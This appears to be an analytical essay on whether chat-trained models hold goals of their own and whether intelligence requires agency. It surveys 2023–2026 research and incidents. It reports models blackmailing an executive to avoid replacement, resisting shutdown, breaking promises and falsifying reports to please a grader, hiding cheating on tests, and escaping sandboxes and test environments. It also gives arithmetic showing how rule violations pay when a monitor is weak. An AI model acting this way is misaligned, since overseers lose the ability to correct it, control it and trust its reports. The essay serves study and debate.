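The early writers usually pictured an oracle that knew the answer and might have a reason to hide it. Chat assistants more often fail by making up an answer when they don't know it, inventing a court case or a scientific reference in the same confident tone they use for facts.

Both stages of training contribute to this. References follow a regular pattern, so a base model can learn to produce convincing ones without knowing whether a particular article exists. Later training can then reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing, a guess is worthwhile however unlikely it is to be right. If a wrong answer instead costs w points, a guess pays only when the chance of being right is above

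w / (1 + w).

A penalty of three points for a wrong answer would make the model decline unless it was at least 75% sure. Developers can make models invent fewer answers by changing the scoring, though users may like an assistant less if it often says it doesn't know. Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its tests for made-up answers and deception more to track progress than to block releases. Afterwards it promised to treat both as possible reasons to block a release.

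Emotional dependence is the other surprise, although the early debate anticipated something like it. *Tools versus agents* argued that a tool AI would favour plans that bring people back for more advice, because most plans work better if the tool goes on overseeing them. The actual attachment seems to have a simpler origin, which is that many people like talking to something patient and supportive, and training on approval makes assistants more like that. Nearly a third of American teenagers say they have "serious conversations" with an AI instead of with people, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main concern.

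The evidence about dependence itself is limited. In the experiments on quarrels, people trusted a model more and were more willing to use it again, but that is far from being unable to do without it. News reports have linked sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide, but they cannot show how common such cases are. The worst cases end as Yudkowsky's story does, but the oracle in the story chose its words for their effect on the patient, while a sycophantic assistant may simply go along with what a despairing person already believes.

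| Failure | Observed in chat assistants? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that please or steer the user | Yes, as sycophancy | Training on approval, with no sign that a hidden agenda is needed |
| Forecasts that make themselves true | No clear case | Training has not rewarded forecasts for coming true after release |
| Answers nobody can check | Yes, mostly in everyday advice | Users lack the knowledge, or no agreed answer exists |
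| Grabbing resources in order to answer | No, though an agent did so on a small scale | Access to software, probably together with rewards for finished tasks |
| Misuse by the person asking | Yes | The one predicted: a working oracle helps whoever asks |
| Talking a keeper into release | No | Companies released the models themselves |
| Confident invention (not on the list) | Yes | Learning to write plausible text, then scoring that rewards guesses |
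| Emotional dependence (barely foreseen) | Reported, but its extent is unknown | People's wish for support, and training on approval |

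## Do chat-trained models pursue goals of their own?

Training on approval explains most of what has gone wrong with chat assistants, without assuming that the models have plans. The early critics of oracles expected something worse, that a capable system would have aims nobody had given it and would hold on to them when people tried to correct it. Since 2023, researchers have designed experiments to look for such aims, and in 2026 AI companies reported incidents that some people take as proof of them.

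### What would count as a goal

Researchers can't easily read a model's goals from its weights, so they mostly look for them in its behaviour. In this sense, a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards the same outcome as its circumstances change. The Lisbon travel agent has one, because it finds another flight when the airline cancels the first, but that goal is the traveller's. To learn whether the agent has a goal of its own, researchers have to change its instructions as well as the obstacles it faces. If the traveller calls off the trip and the agent stops, it was only carrying out a request, but if it buys the seat anyway, it is steering towards something the traveller did not ask for.

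The definition doesn't depend on whether a system has feelings, and systems can meet it to varying degrees. A chess program, for example, steers every game towards checkmate but has no goals outside chess.

### Soares's argument from long tasks

People had begun to ask when those who had expected AI agents would admit that language models didn't want anything. Nate Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), using this behavioural sense of "wanting". He argued that the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long projects were more or less the same fact.

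Soares argues that the world interferes with every long plan, so a system that reliably finishes such plans must be good at noticing obstacles, getting past them and returning to its course. This is all he means by wanting. In an example he took from Yudkowsky, a blender doesn't want apples, but people might start to say it did if it threw out the oranges someone had put in it and crawled off to fetch apples.

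Long tasks strongly favour this kind of persistence. If a project runs into 50 surprises, a system that recovers from each one 90% of the time finishes about one project in 200. With a 99% recovery rate it finishes three in five, and with 99.9% it finishes 19 in 20.

Soares added a second claim, for which he said he had even less argument, that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its training rewarded. Humans were selected for leaving descendants, but they came to want things like good meals and the admiration of friends, and their invention of birth control showed that descendants had never been their aim. An AI that is good at long tasks might likewise pursue a mix of things that were correlated with reward in training, and anyone who then tried to shut it down would be "just another obstacle".

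### What his critics wanted

The main objection was that Soares had used "want" in two senses. If someone asks a model how to achieve X, and it proposes good plans and adapts them to setbacks, then by his definition it wants X. But the user can change what it wants by typing a different request. The arguments for danger depend on aims that people cannot see, test or redirect, and skill at long tasks does not by itself imply such aims.

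Another objection was that someone could train an AI to work on six-month projects by having a person rate how sensible each hour of its work looked. Such an AI might aim for work that a rater would approve of and not care how the project turned out. Soares had argued that the world is too unpredictable for a system to hand over a complete plan in advance, just as no chess program can list its moves before the game starts. His critics answered that people can ask the system for one move at a time, and that nothing needs to want the final outcome between requests.

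One critic asked for a falsifiable forecast and offered one. They gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, they were 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others replied that "tool-like" was itself in dispute and that nobody knew how to measure it. The critic suggested asking a panel of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things, which would at least have allowed a bet.

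Another critic theorized that a system that gets high reward in many different settings is likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. This tendency should grow with general competence and not especially with skill at long tasks. Unlike Soares's theory, this one specifies what the system would want, so researchers can test it by changing what the model believes will earn reward.

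A reviewer looking back at the post a year later accepted that being good at long tasks and wanting things go together, but did not accept that this leads to disaster. An AI could want to finish a job and also want to act with integrity, as people do, and its desire for integrity could win when the two conflict.

### Measures of persistence

AI agents using GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, and agents can now complete tasks that take more than a day. By Soares's argument, the models of 2026 should therefore show much more wanting than GPT-4 did. Two studies from 2025 come close to measuring this.

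*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) tested models on simple generated exercises meant to isolate abilities such as persistence and adaptability, then compared their scores with results on SWE-Bench, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. A simple measure of adaptability, borrowed from developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-Bench results, and three other measures correlated above 0.8. This fits the first half of Soares's argument. However, any two abilities that improve with each generation of models will correlate, and the exercises measure how well a model adapts when someone wants it to, not whether it will stop when told to.

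In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a different question, how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, used those estimates to predict how well it should do on the whole task, and compared the prediction with its actual performance. Most models did worse than predicted, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. Models at that time were less single-minded than the AI Soares describes, which relentlessly removes obstacles, even when a user had supplied the goal.

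### Threatening a model with replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known attempt to provoke a model into protecting itself. The researchers gave models control of an email account at an invented company. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials, and several models from other companies did so in about 80%.

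The researchers varied two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the company's plans and the goal in the model's instructions. Either alone could produce harmful behaviour, and the behaviour almost disappeared when they removed both. An explicit instruction against such behaviour cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The same model blackmailed in 55% of trials where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

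When a model causes harm after being told directly not to, it is hard to blame misunderstanding. But the researchers designed the situation so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and the email account contained little except the threat and the means to counter it. A model trained on many thrillers might recognize this plot and expect blackmail to come next. The experiment shows that models will act this way under the right pressure, but it provides little evidence about whether they care about surviving outside such a story.

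### Switching a model off in the middle of a task

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran a shutdown test close to one that a reader of Zack Davis's dialogue proposed in 2023. They gave models a series of simple problems on a computer and warned them partway through that the machine would shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish, up to 97% of the time in one setting, and some did so even when instructed to allow it.

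Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model was told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. When they stated that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained, the models they tested complied. Schlatter and colleagues also found that the wording mattered a great deal, including how clear and firm the instruction was. But models also resisted more when the prompt suggested that they would never run again, which unclear priorities do not explain.

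Bengio and colleagues fairly describe the finding as resistance to shutdown in the face of incomplete objectives. As Soares had predicted, the models mostly behaved as if shutdown would keep them from finishing a task. They behaved much less like systems that value their own existence, since they often complied with a clear order to stop.

### Siding with the grader

The most direct test of whether a model acquired a goal in training concerns reward. It depends on the distinction between reward hacking and reward seeking, which people often blur. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) illustrates the difference with examples. Reward hacking means doing something that scores well but that the developers did not intend. In a well-known case, a program learned to spin a boat in circles, though it had no concept of being scored. Reward seeking means working out what would score well and acting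 on it. A model that could rig a test but refrains because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as its developers wish.

For that reason, ordinary testing can't detect reward seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

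They worked with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. They generated thousands of documents, including memos, articles and style guides, set in a world where the automated grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences. If f stands for using comprehensions, the measure is

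gap = (rate of f when the grader likes f and leadership does not) − (rate of f when leadership likes f and the grader does not).

A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and a model that follows the grader has a large positive one. Each design choice rules out another explanation. The documents describe what each party likes but not how models behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or treat them as a test. They included a second party with opposing preferences because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might assume that users do too, and write them to please the users.

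To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership. On short programming problems, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was still right for the grader and leadership versions, but it showed the user version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version. That is possible, but the result also means that the method has a blind spot or bias they have not fully explained.

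They then applied the method to four snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later the snapshot, the more strongly it sided with the grader, whether the opponent was the user, the leadership or an invented EU law. When they set the other parties against each other, the gap changed little from snapshot to snapshot. RL had apparently made the model more attentive to whatever scored it, rather than more obedient to authorities in general.

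A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing command, then found it could not complete its task without that command. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing, and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished |
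|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot followed the grader in both columns, so its honesty in the right-hand column is not reassuring. Before it had seen any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the left-hand column. Its private reasoning sometimes spelled out the choice. In one run it recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, considered how the grader would mark the attempt, and noted that it was about to commit "explicit deception". The researchers picked such transcripts for their clarity, so they don't show how often the model reasoned this way. The result held in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

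Of all the evidence, this comes closest to showing a goal of the model's own. The snapshot steered towards a high score when its beliefs about the grader changed, and did so against its developers' wishes. But the evidence comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. OpenAI did not release these snapshots, which had not yet had the training meant to make a model honest. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an independent attempt to reproduce the effect that did not find it. The attempt used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after RL. Olmo's training may have been too light or too different to have the same effect, or the effect may be less general than the o3 results suggest.

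RL seems able to produce reward seeking, but the amount varies a great deal from model to model. The evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tests. In the one built on OpenAI's open model, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the one built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that the Kimi model took to cheating less readily.

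### Why such a trait would spread

Developers do not set out to reward thinking about the grader, so its spread needs an explanation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found one in evolutionary biology. The Price equation describes how a trait becomes more common in a population when its carriers leave more offspring. In training, attempts at a task take the place of organisms and the score takes the place of offspring. In its simplest form,

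change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and score / average score.

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, against 50% for the rest. If one round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.45), or about 11.8%. The odds grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, so the share is about 41% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. It grows because thinking about the grader is correlated with success, even though nobody rewarded that thinking itself. Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on language models trained with a common RL method, and its estimates closely matched the changes they observed.

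The same arithmetic suggests why reward seeking, in particular, might win. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework for measuring such pressures and predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Suppose a trick works on only one kind of task, and each round of training on that task multiplies the trick's odds by 1.5, while a round on any task multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by 1.2. After twenty rounds on a single kind of task, the trick's odds have grown more than 3,000-fold and those of thinking about the grader only 38-fold. If the twenty rounds are instead spread across twenty kinds of task, each trick's odds grow only 1.5-fold, while those of thinking about the grader still grow 38-fold.

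In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could likewise make reasoning about reward dominant, however rare it was at the start. This is a problem for developers, because varied training is also how they get a model that is good at many things. But the prediction assumes that thinking about the grader helps a little on nearly every task, and how much it helps depends on how well developers build their graders. If a grader checks exactly what the developers want, doing the task honestly scores just as well as thinking about the grader.

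### Agents outside their test environments

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People disagree about how to interpret these incidents.

Sam (2026), in the sceptical newsletter *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, gives two readings. Either the companies' network security and testing were slapdash, or their models are close to escaping their makers' control. Sam says the companies broadly favour the second. Both could be true, since poor security explains how agents could get out but not why they tried.

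The consultant Markus Brinsa has a simpler explanation. In *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the agents went too far in pursuing a task that people had given them, and had not developed an agenda of their own. They were being evaluated on their hacking ability, and OpenAI had relaxed some of their usual restrictions to see what they could do.

That still leaves the question of why a model that can explain its safety rules would break them. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, answers with an analysis of incentives. In the training Baum considers, an agent gains reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose success is worth 1 point and getting caught costs 2. An agent that respects the rules succeeds 30% of the time and one that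 breaks them 80% of the time. Breaking the rules then pays whenever

0.8 − 2d > 0.3,

where d is the chance that the monitor notices, or in other words whenever d is below 25%. If the monitor starts out catching 30% of violations, training favours obedience. If the agent gets better at avoiding notice and the figure drops to 10%, training favours violations. More training can therefore make an agent less safe.

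In Baum's terms, such an agent treats a rule as an obstacle to get around rather than as evidence of what people want. It might also learn to follow rules only when it recognises that it is being trained in good conduct, and so describe them perfectly when asked but ignore them while working. This argument is about incentives, not how OpenAI trained the agents in question, so it shows only that reward could have produced their behaviour.

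Anthropic's figures suggest that developers can substantially reduce this behaviour. The company tests its models in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that it deliberately weakens so that a model could escape if it tried. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. A drop of more than 90% between closely related models is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive that comes with capability. The result is less reassuring because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, and a model that seeks reward would behave best when it suspected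 a test.

### Characters, rewards and eagerness

Three explanations of all this behaviour are in circulation, and each gives a different meaning to the claim that tools become agents.

One explanation is that models imitate the characters in their training text. Bengio and colleagues trace drives such as self-preservation partly to this imitation. This explanation fits the blackmail experiment, since threatened employees and threatened machines in fiction resort to blackmail. It explains the o3 results much less well, because few people in human text care how an automated grader scores a quotation mark. The later snapshots also followed the grader more than the earlier ones, even though all four came from the same run and so had learned from the same human text.

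If chat-trained models' apparent goals came only from imitation, a tool trained on human writing could already imitate agents, and a suitable role and some software would be enough to turn it into one. Tallinn's warning that a tool is easily converted would then be more serious than he knew, because the resulting agent would have imitated motives as well as abilities. Developers could respond by changing the training text or the character the model plays, as persona researchers propose.

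A second explanation is that RL rewards certain habits until they become general. This accounts for the rise across the o3 run, the effect of training models to cheat, and much else that developers see. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program or playing down problems in their work. It adds that this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent, which is what one would expect if the habits had only partly settled into a single aim.

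On this view, tools become agents because developers accidentally give them aims by training them on outcomes, not simply because they get more intelligent. Soares would then be right that the aims arrive along with the skill, but only because companies have used the same training to produce both. LawZero is betting that developers can produce the skill without the aims.

The remaining possibility is that models are too eager to complete their tasks. They finish the problems because someone told them to, and they misjudge what they are allowed to do along the way. Clearer instructions stopped some models from resisting shutdown, and the agents in the July case were working on an evaluation they had been given. If this account is right, the goal is always the user's, and harmful side effects occur only because the request left out something the user cares about. A better assistant or a better-written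 request would then fix most of the problem.

But eagerness to help doesn't easily explain why a model would conceal what it did. The web page that accompanies If Anyone Builds It collects users' reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hid its cheating on programming problems in other files. A model that had only misunderstood its task would have no reason to hide its work. The o3 snapshot that broke its promise had not misunderstood either, since it described what it was doing as deception.

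Eagerness and reward are also compatible explanations. A model trained on thousands of tasks that score only when finished will tend to treat finishing as what people want, so a habit that training rewarded may look to the user like an over-eager reading of the request. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the cause is a misreading, explaining the limits should be enough. If the model has learned to attend to its score, an explanation will work only as long as the model predicts that respecting the limits will score well.

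Reward probably explains the largest share of the evidence from 2026, strengthening behavior that models first learn by imitation. None of the experiments found a model that kept to one long-term aim of its own, such as survival or gaining resources, across many unrelated situations. The closest they found to a stable aim was getting a good score, which for most purposes means pursuing whatever people have chosen to reward. But Højmark and colleagues caution that a model might also seek good scores to keep its developers from changing some other aim that it hides, and their measure can't distinguish this from valuing the score for its own sake.

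### In answers or only in actions

Most of this evidence comes from agents, partly because a model needs an email account to blackmail an executive and a command line to stop a shutdown. A chat assistant with no tools has neither, so its good record on these points doesn't show what it would do if it had them.

Reward seeking, however, does show up in plain answers. In the o3 study, the rise was clearest on short programming problems that a model solves in a single reply, and on the test of the broken promise. The rise was smaller and the evidence mixed on more realistic programming exercises, where the model worked step by step as an agent. The researchers do not know why, though the models may have recalled the invented documents less often in a more complicated setting. Their blog summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes a case with no programming.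 A user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number, and the model answered "4" after a stray block of data beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

Højmark and colleagues did not measure ordinary conversation in that study, and they expect results there to differ. A chat model may have learned habits that please users without representing a grader, and might start to reason about its score only on tasks that resemble its RL training. That would fit the evidence on sycophancy, which habit alone can explain. It also fits the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the coin-toss outcome that suited the Assistant, showing a preference in plain text although it had no task to finish.

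An assistant that only answers questions can therefore still acquire an aim in training if developers score its answers. This does little harm when the score depends on whether the answers are true, but when it depends on whether they convince a grader, the model has an incentive to give a convincing answer rather than a correct one.

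## Does greater intelligence require agency?

An assistant that only answers questions and has no aims of its own would be a poor substitute for agents if agents were bound to be more intelligent. Branwen argued in 2016 that they are. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is best known for its market argument, but Branwen thought a second argument mattered more, that a system able to choose what to compute, look up and try will give better answers. If so, agents would outperform tools even at answering questions.

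### Choosing what to learn from

Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a glue fails. Each test shows only whether the glue held at one temperature. If the tests arrive at random temperatures, the system needs about a thousand of them to locate the failure point to within roughly a tenth of a degree. If the system chooses each temperature, it can start at 50 and halve the remaining range with every test, so it needs only ten. For an allowed error of ε, the number of tests needed is proportional to 1/ε when the temperatures are random and to log(1/ε) when the system chooses them. Branwen cites this result from research on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it would learn most from.

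The same advantage appears wherever a program can make choices. A neural network computing an answer can choose which parts of the input to focus on, how long to compute and when to use an external memory. During training, it can choose which examples to study. Other programs can choose the network's design, and a system that interacts with the world can choose its own experiments.

Branwen's most vivid case is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. Then it played against itself and became superhuman, partly because it reached positions that had never come up in the human games. A program that learns only from good players' games may not learn how to respond to moves so bad that nobody in those games plays them.

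Another of Branwen's cases is weaker. YouTube replaced a model that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one trained by RL, and the lead developer called the change the site's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. The gain came from the new model's ability to "lead the users toward a different state". It got better at influencing what people watched, which doesn't show that it would have answered any question about them more accurately.

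### What the "trivial proof" proves

Branwen also offers a general argument, which the essay calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always decline to act and just answer, so it can do anything a tool can. If T is the set of ways a tool can behave and A is the larger set open to an agent, then

best score in A ≥ best score in T.

The inequality is correct because adding options never lowers the best available score. But it describes the best possible agent, and developers get whatever agent their training produces. Branwen acknowledges this limit in a parenthesis, noting that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and tasks long enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the effort.

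Suppose a hypothetical travel assistant gets equal numbers of geography and timetable questions. It answers geography questions correctly 95% of the time from memory, but only 60% of the time when it relies on the web, where it reads a lot of confused forum posts. It answers timetable questions correctly 40% of the time from memory and 70% of the time with the web.

A version that never searches answers 67.5% of questions correctly. One that searches exactly when it should gets 82.5%, and one that always makes the wrong choice gets 50%. An assistant that chooses correctly with probability q scores 50 + 32.5q, so it needs to choose correctly at least 54% of the time to beat the version that never searches. If it tossed a coin, it would do slightly worse than that version. The agent's best possible score is higher, as Branwen's proof implies, but it can also score lower than if it never searched.

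The inequality also allows for agents and tools to be equally intelligent, and Branwen accepts that someone could agree with the proof and still believe they are. Nor does the inequality account for limited computing power. In practice, computing power that a developer uses to teach a model to act is no longer available for teaching it to predict, and the proof doesn't show which is the better use.

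### A forklift and a set of services

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), Boaz Barak replied to Branwen that training a large model to predict fixed data is hard to beat as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. Barak did not deny that agents are useful, that people will build them, or that they will often run without a human in the loop. For GPT-3.5, Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computing went into the predictor and the rest into a light "adapter" that turned it into a chatbot. In this view, an agent would likewise be a thin layer on top of a very large predictor that has no goals.

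The predictor's advantage comes from how much feedback it gets. It receives a correction at every token, trillions of times, whereas a model in RL may write thousands of tokens and get back one number. Branwen calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but argues that it is the least bad way to learn to control something.

Barak also argued that if nearly all of an agent's intelligence comes from a model that other agents can use too, the future is more likely to hold many agents with competing aims than one that dominates everyone. He added that such a world might not be any safer.

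In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a different way of doing without a single powerful agent. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. One service might translate, another design circuits, and others develop and test new services. Together they could do whatever a general agent could. They could even speed up AI research without any individual system needing to improve itself or having that as a goal, because the improvement would happen in the development process. Branwen's essay lists the report as the opposing view, on which narrow tools win economically despite the benefits of agency.

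Drexler was wrong that AI services would be narrow. Developers found that one model trained on everything works better than a collection of specialists, and the K2-Horizon team even trained five specialists and then merged them into one model. His view that the services would be bounded has held up better. A company's general model usually runs as thousands of separate copies, each of which handles its own request and then stops. But the jobs have quickly been getting longer, and a copy that works alone for a day doesn't fit the idea of a bounded service well.

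### How well models predict

In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that bears directly on whether greater intelligence requires agency. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many methods of modern AI are "mostly harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The post gives scores for 13 of the company's base models, going back to GPT-3.5.

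The score is the model's average training penalty per token on text it has not seen, in this case code from OpenAI's codebase. Researchers call it log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower is better.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. This means the typical probability a model gave to the actual next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These gains compound with each token, so over a 100-token passage, the model at 0.76 gives the real text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 does.

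Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these scores for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast, though the multiple could be anywhere from four to ten depending on the method of fitting. Prediction was still improving, much faster than before, in the year when AI began to settle famous open problems.

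The cause may be mundane. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once it succeeded, it could apply two years of ordinary research and its unused computing power more or less at once.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, the same text contains fewer of them and each is harder to predict. A file of 300 tokens at a loss of 0.90 per token and the same file split into 270 tokens at a loss of 1.00 are predicted equally well,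 so comparing loss per token could hide a real improvement.

A bigger limitation is that nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

### What reasoning adds

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it does not depend on RL, the training stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, gives a comparison that supports his point. The index is Anthropic's combined score for general ability.

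| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, but OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with a great deal of RL to reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to that training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar but smaller gain, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o mostly through better prediction. Its loss is 0.028 lower, which was more than a year's progress at the old rate, and it scores ten points higher. So both kinds of training raise the index, and in this period RL raised it more.

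Broader evidence supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress came from work done after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into RL. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures.

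A coincidence in time is weak evidence by itself, since plenty else happened in 2024. nostalgebraist strengthens the case by looking at companies separately. The 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace of progress also roughly doubled. Many people attribute this later jump to coding agents helping with the research, but nostalgebraist suggests it could be the same step up in RL, reaching Anthropic about a year later. Two companies speeding up by the same factor at different times is better evidence of a shared cause than a single industry-wide speed-up would be, though it isn't conclusive.

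The acceleration of 2026 gives the opposite test, because prediction improved greatly. On the forklift view, the capability indexes should have jumped too, but they did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December that found no matching break in Epoch's index or METR's own. METR suggests that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, and that OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between this skill and raw prediction. The work is unfinished, and METR presents this as one possible explanation.

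People still disagree about whether RL adds intelligence or only brings out what pretraining put there. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the second view, that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the scaffold lets the model apply it. If RL does nothing more than this, its gains should stop at a limit set by pretraining. One forum commenter predicted in 2025 that the gains would run out, because RL had been catching up with pretraining in its use of computing power and could do that only once. By that commenter's estimate, RL and pretraining already used almost equal amounts of computing power for xAI's Grok 4. If so, Barak's figure of 99.9% describes 2022 and is now out of date.

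AlphaGo is a reason to doubt that training data sets a ceiling on ability, since its self-play found moves that were not in its data. Language models get something similar from RL on checkable tasks, because each check gives them information that no training text contained. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, though they say it is unclear how far that training can go without better base models. I don't think the record as a whole settles the question.

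 Prediction supplies most of what these models know, and RL now supplies a large part of what they can do with it.

### Thinking and acting

These gains support Branwen's argument about one kind of choice, how to use computation. A reasoning model answers better because it decides which approach to try, when to give up on it and how long to keep going. Eight years before o1, Branwen listed the choice of how much to compute among the advantages of agents.

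But o1 did not have to act on anything to get its 15.5 points. It wrote out its reasoning and then replied, and when OpenAI first put it into ChatGPT, it could neither browse the web nor run code. A system can make many choices about its own thinking without making any about the world. Karnofsky's tool was always meant to work this way, doing any amount of searching and comparing before it displayed a result.

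Branwen uses "agency" for both kinds of choice, which makes his conclusion look stronger than it is. He counts attention, the mechanism by which a network concentrates on parts of its input, as a kind of agency. Every modern language model has attention, including a base model that can only continue a text. If attention makes a system an agent, then tools are inferior, but only because no modern language model counts as a tool. The oracle that people argued about in 2012 could have had attention and long reasoning and still been an oracle.

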